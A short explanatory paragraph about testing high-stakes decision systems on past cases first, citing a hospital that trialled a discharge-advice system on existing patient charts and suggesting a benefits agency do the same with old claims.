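When a mistake could cause serious harm, a study can start with cases where the outcome won't affect anyone. Researchers at a large American hospital first had doctors and medical students use existing patient charts to try a system that advises on discharging patients. A benefits agency could similarly have its reviewers work through old cases and count the mistakes they catch before any claimant's income depends on the result.
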